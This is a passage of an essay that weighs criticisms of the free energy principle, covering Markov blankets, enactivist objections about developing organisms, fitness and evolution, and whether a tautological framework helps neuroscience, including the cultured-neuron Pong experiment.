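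A Markov blanket is defined as a pattern of influence or independence, regardless of what made it, so a system can have one without producing its own boundary. A cell makes the molecules of its own membrane and a stone doesn't produce its surface, but both can have a Markov blanket.

Enactivists' deeper objection is that living things alter the constraints on their own behaviour, so the relevant variables, and the laws that relate them, can change over a lifetime. A tadpole, for example, breathes through gills but switches to lungs as it becomes a frog. Di Paolo and colleagues argue that a steady state cannot describe such changes because its probabilities are fixed.

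A system with a steady-state density can still depend on its history. Suppose a young songbird learns one of two dialects, and the surprisal of the states between them is 20 nats higher than that of either dialect. Switching dialects then takes roughly e²⁰, or about 500 million, times as long as settling into one, so the bird keeps the dialect it learned. The steady-state density gives both dialects the same probability, so it can't be used to predict which one this bird will sing tomorrow. It would match how often this bird sings each dialect only if the bird lived long enough to switch many times.

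The version based on paths avoids this problem by starting from the bird's actual state, and it needs no steady state. Beck and Ramstead add that many criticisms of blankets, including those based on organisms that exchange matter with their surroundings, concern blankets that cannot move, whereas the blankets in their method can. Both replies answer the literal charge that the principle requires a fixed steady state and a fixed partition. However, both still begin with a list of variables and a form for the laws, so a model of the tadpole that includes the oxygen in its lungs has to include lungs from the start.

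One could list the positions of all the molecules instead, since the laws that govern them stay the same throughout. So the enactive critique shows that nobody has yet derived a useful large-scale description that acquires new variables as the frog develops, not that the mathematics cannot describe a frog. Such a derivation would largely answer the critique, and Di Paolo and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming it is impossible. They also accept that the principle's methods can help researchers analyse particular data.

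*A Matter of Time* (2026), which proposes a general theory of agency, takes roughly this middle position, using the principle's tools without adopting its universal claim. It uses Markov blankets and active inference to redescribe how a system's parts depend on one another over time, but explains agency by other means, including a form of self-sustaining organisation. It denies that having a Markov blanket makes a system alive or an agent.

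Evolution raises a similar difficulty. In 2012 Friston, Thornton and Clark equated fitness with negative free energy, and a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues asks why anyone should accept this. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and die. A salmon that stayed at sea might live longer but would leave no offspring. Supporters of the principle can correctly say that spawning and dying is a salmon's characteristic path, but the principle takes that path as given, and it is natural selection that explains why salmon have it.

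### What a tautology can do for neuroscience

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains work, argues that the principle is a poor starting point for understanding the human brain because it is a tautology that applies equally to bacteria and to people. He also finds it easier to think about a feedback controller as a feedback controller than as a system that predicts its own state and acts to make the prediction true.

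A tautology can be useful if it exposes mistakes. Economists rely on the identity that a household's savings equal its income minus its spending. The identity can't explain why one household saves more than another, but any forecast that violates it must be wrong. In its general form, the free energy principle gives neuroscientists little help of this kind. It rules out very few of their models, because almost any model of a persisting system can be rewritten to fit it.

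Defenders reply that a general framework is meant to provide a common language, and that more specific theories can supply the detail. They can also point to experiments that the framework inspired. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues connected cultured neurons to a simulated game of Pong. Drawing on active inference, they gave the neurons predictable stimulation after a hit and unpredictable stimulation after a miss. They reported signs of learning within five minutes of play, but not in the control conditions.

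The experiment suggests that the principle can be useful to neuroscientists, since it led them to try something they might not otherwise have tried. It isn't evidence for the principle. The idea that neurons will reorganise their activity to avoid unpredictable input is an extra hypothesis, and a culture that ignored the stimulation would have minimised free energy just as well under a different generative model. Active inference more generally also depends on extra hypotheses, because its assumptions about what an agent prefers do not follow from the existence of a Markov blanket. Some supporters therefore treat it as a separate theory inspired by the principle.

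A theorem can't settle this argument. If models based on active inference predict behaviour or neural activity better than models from control theory or reinforcement learning, neuroscientists will have a reason to use them. If the models make the same predictions, researchers can use whichever they find easier to work with, and Byrnes's preference for the simpler description is as good a reason for choosing as any other.
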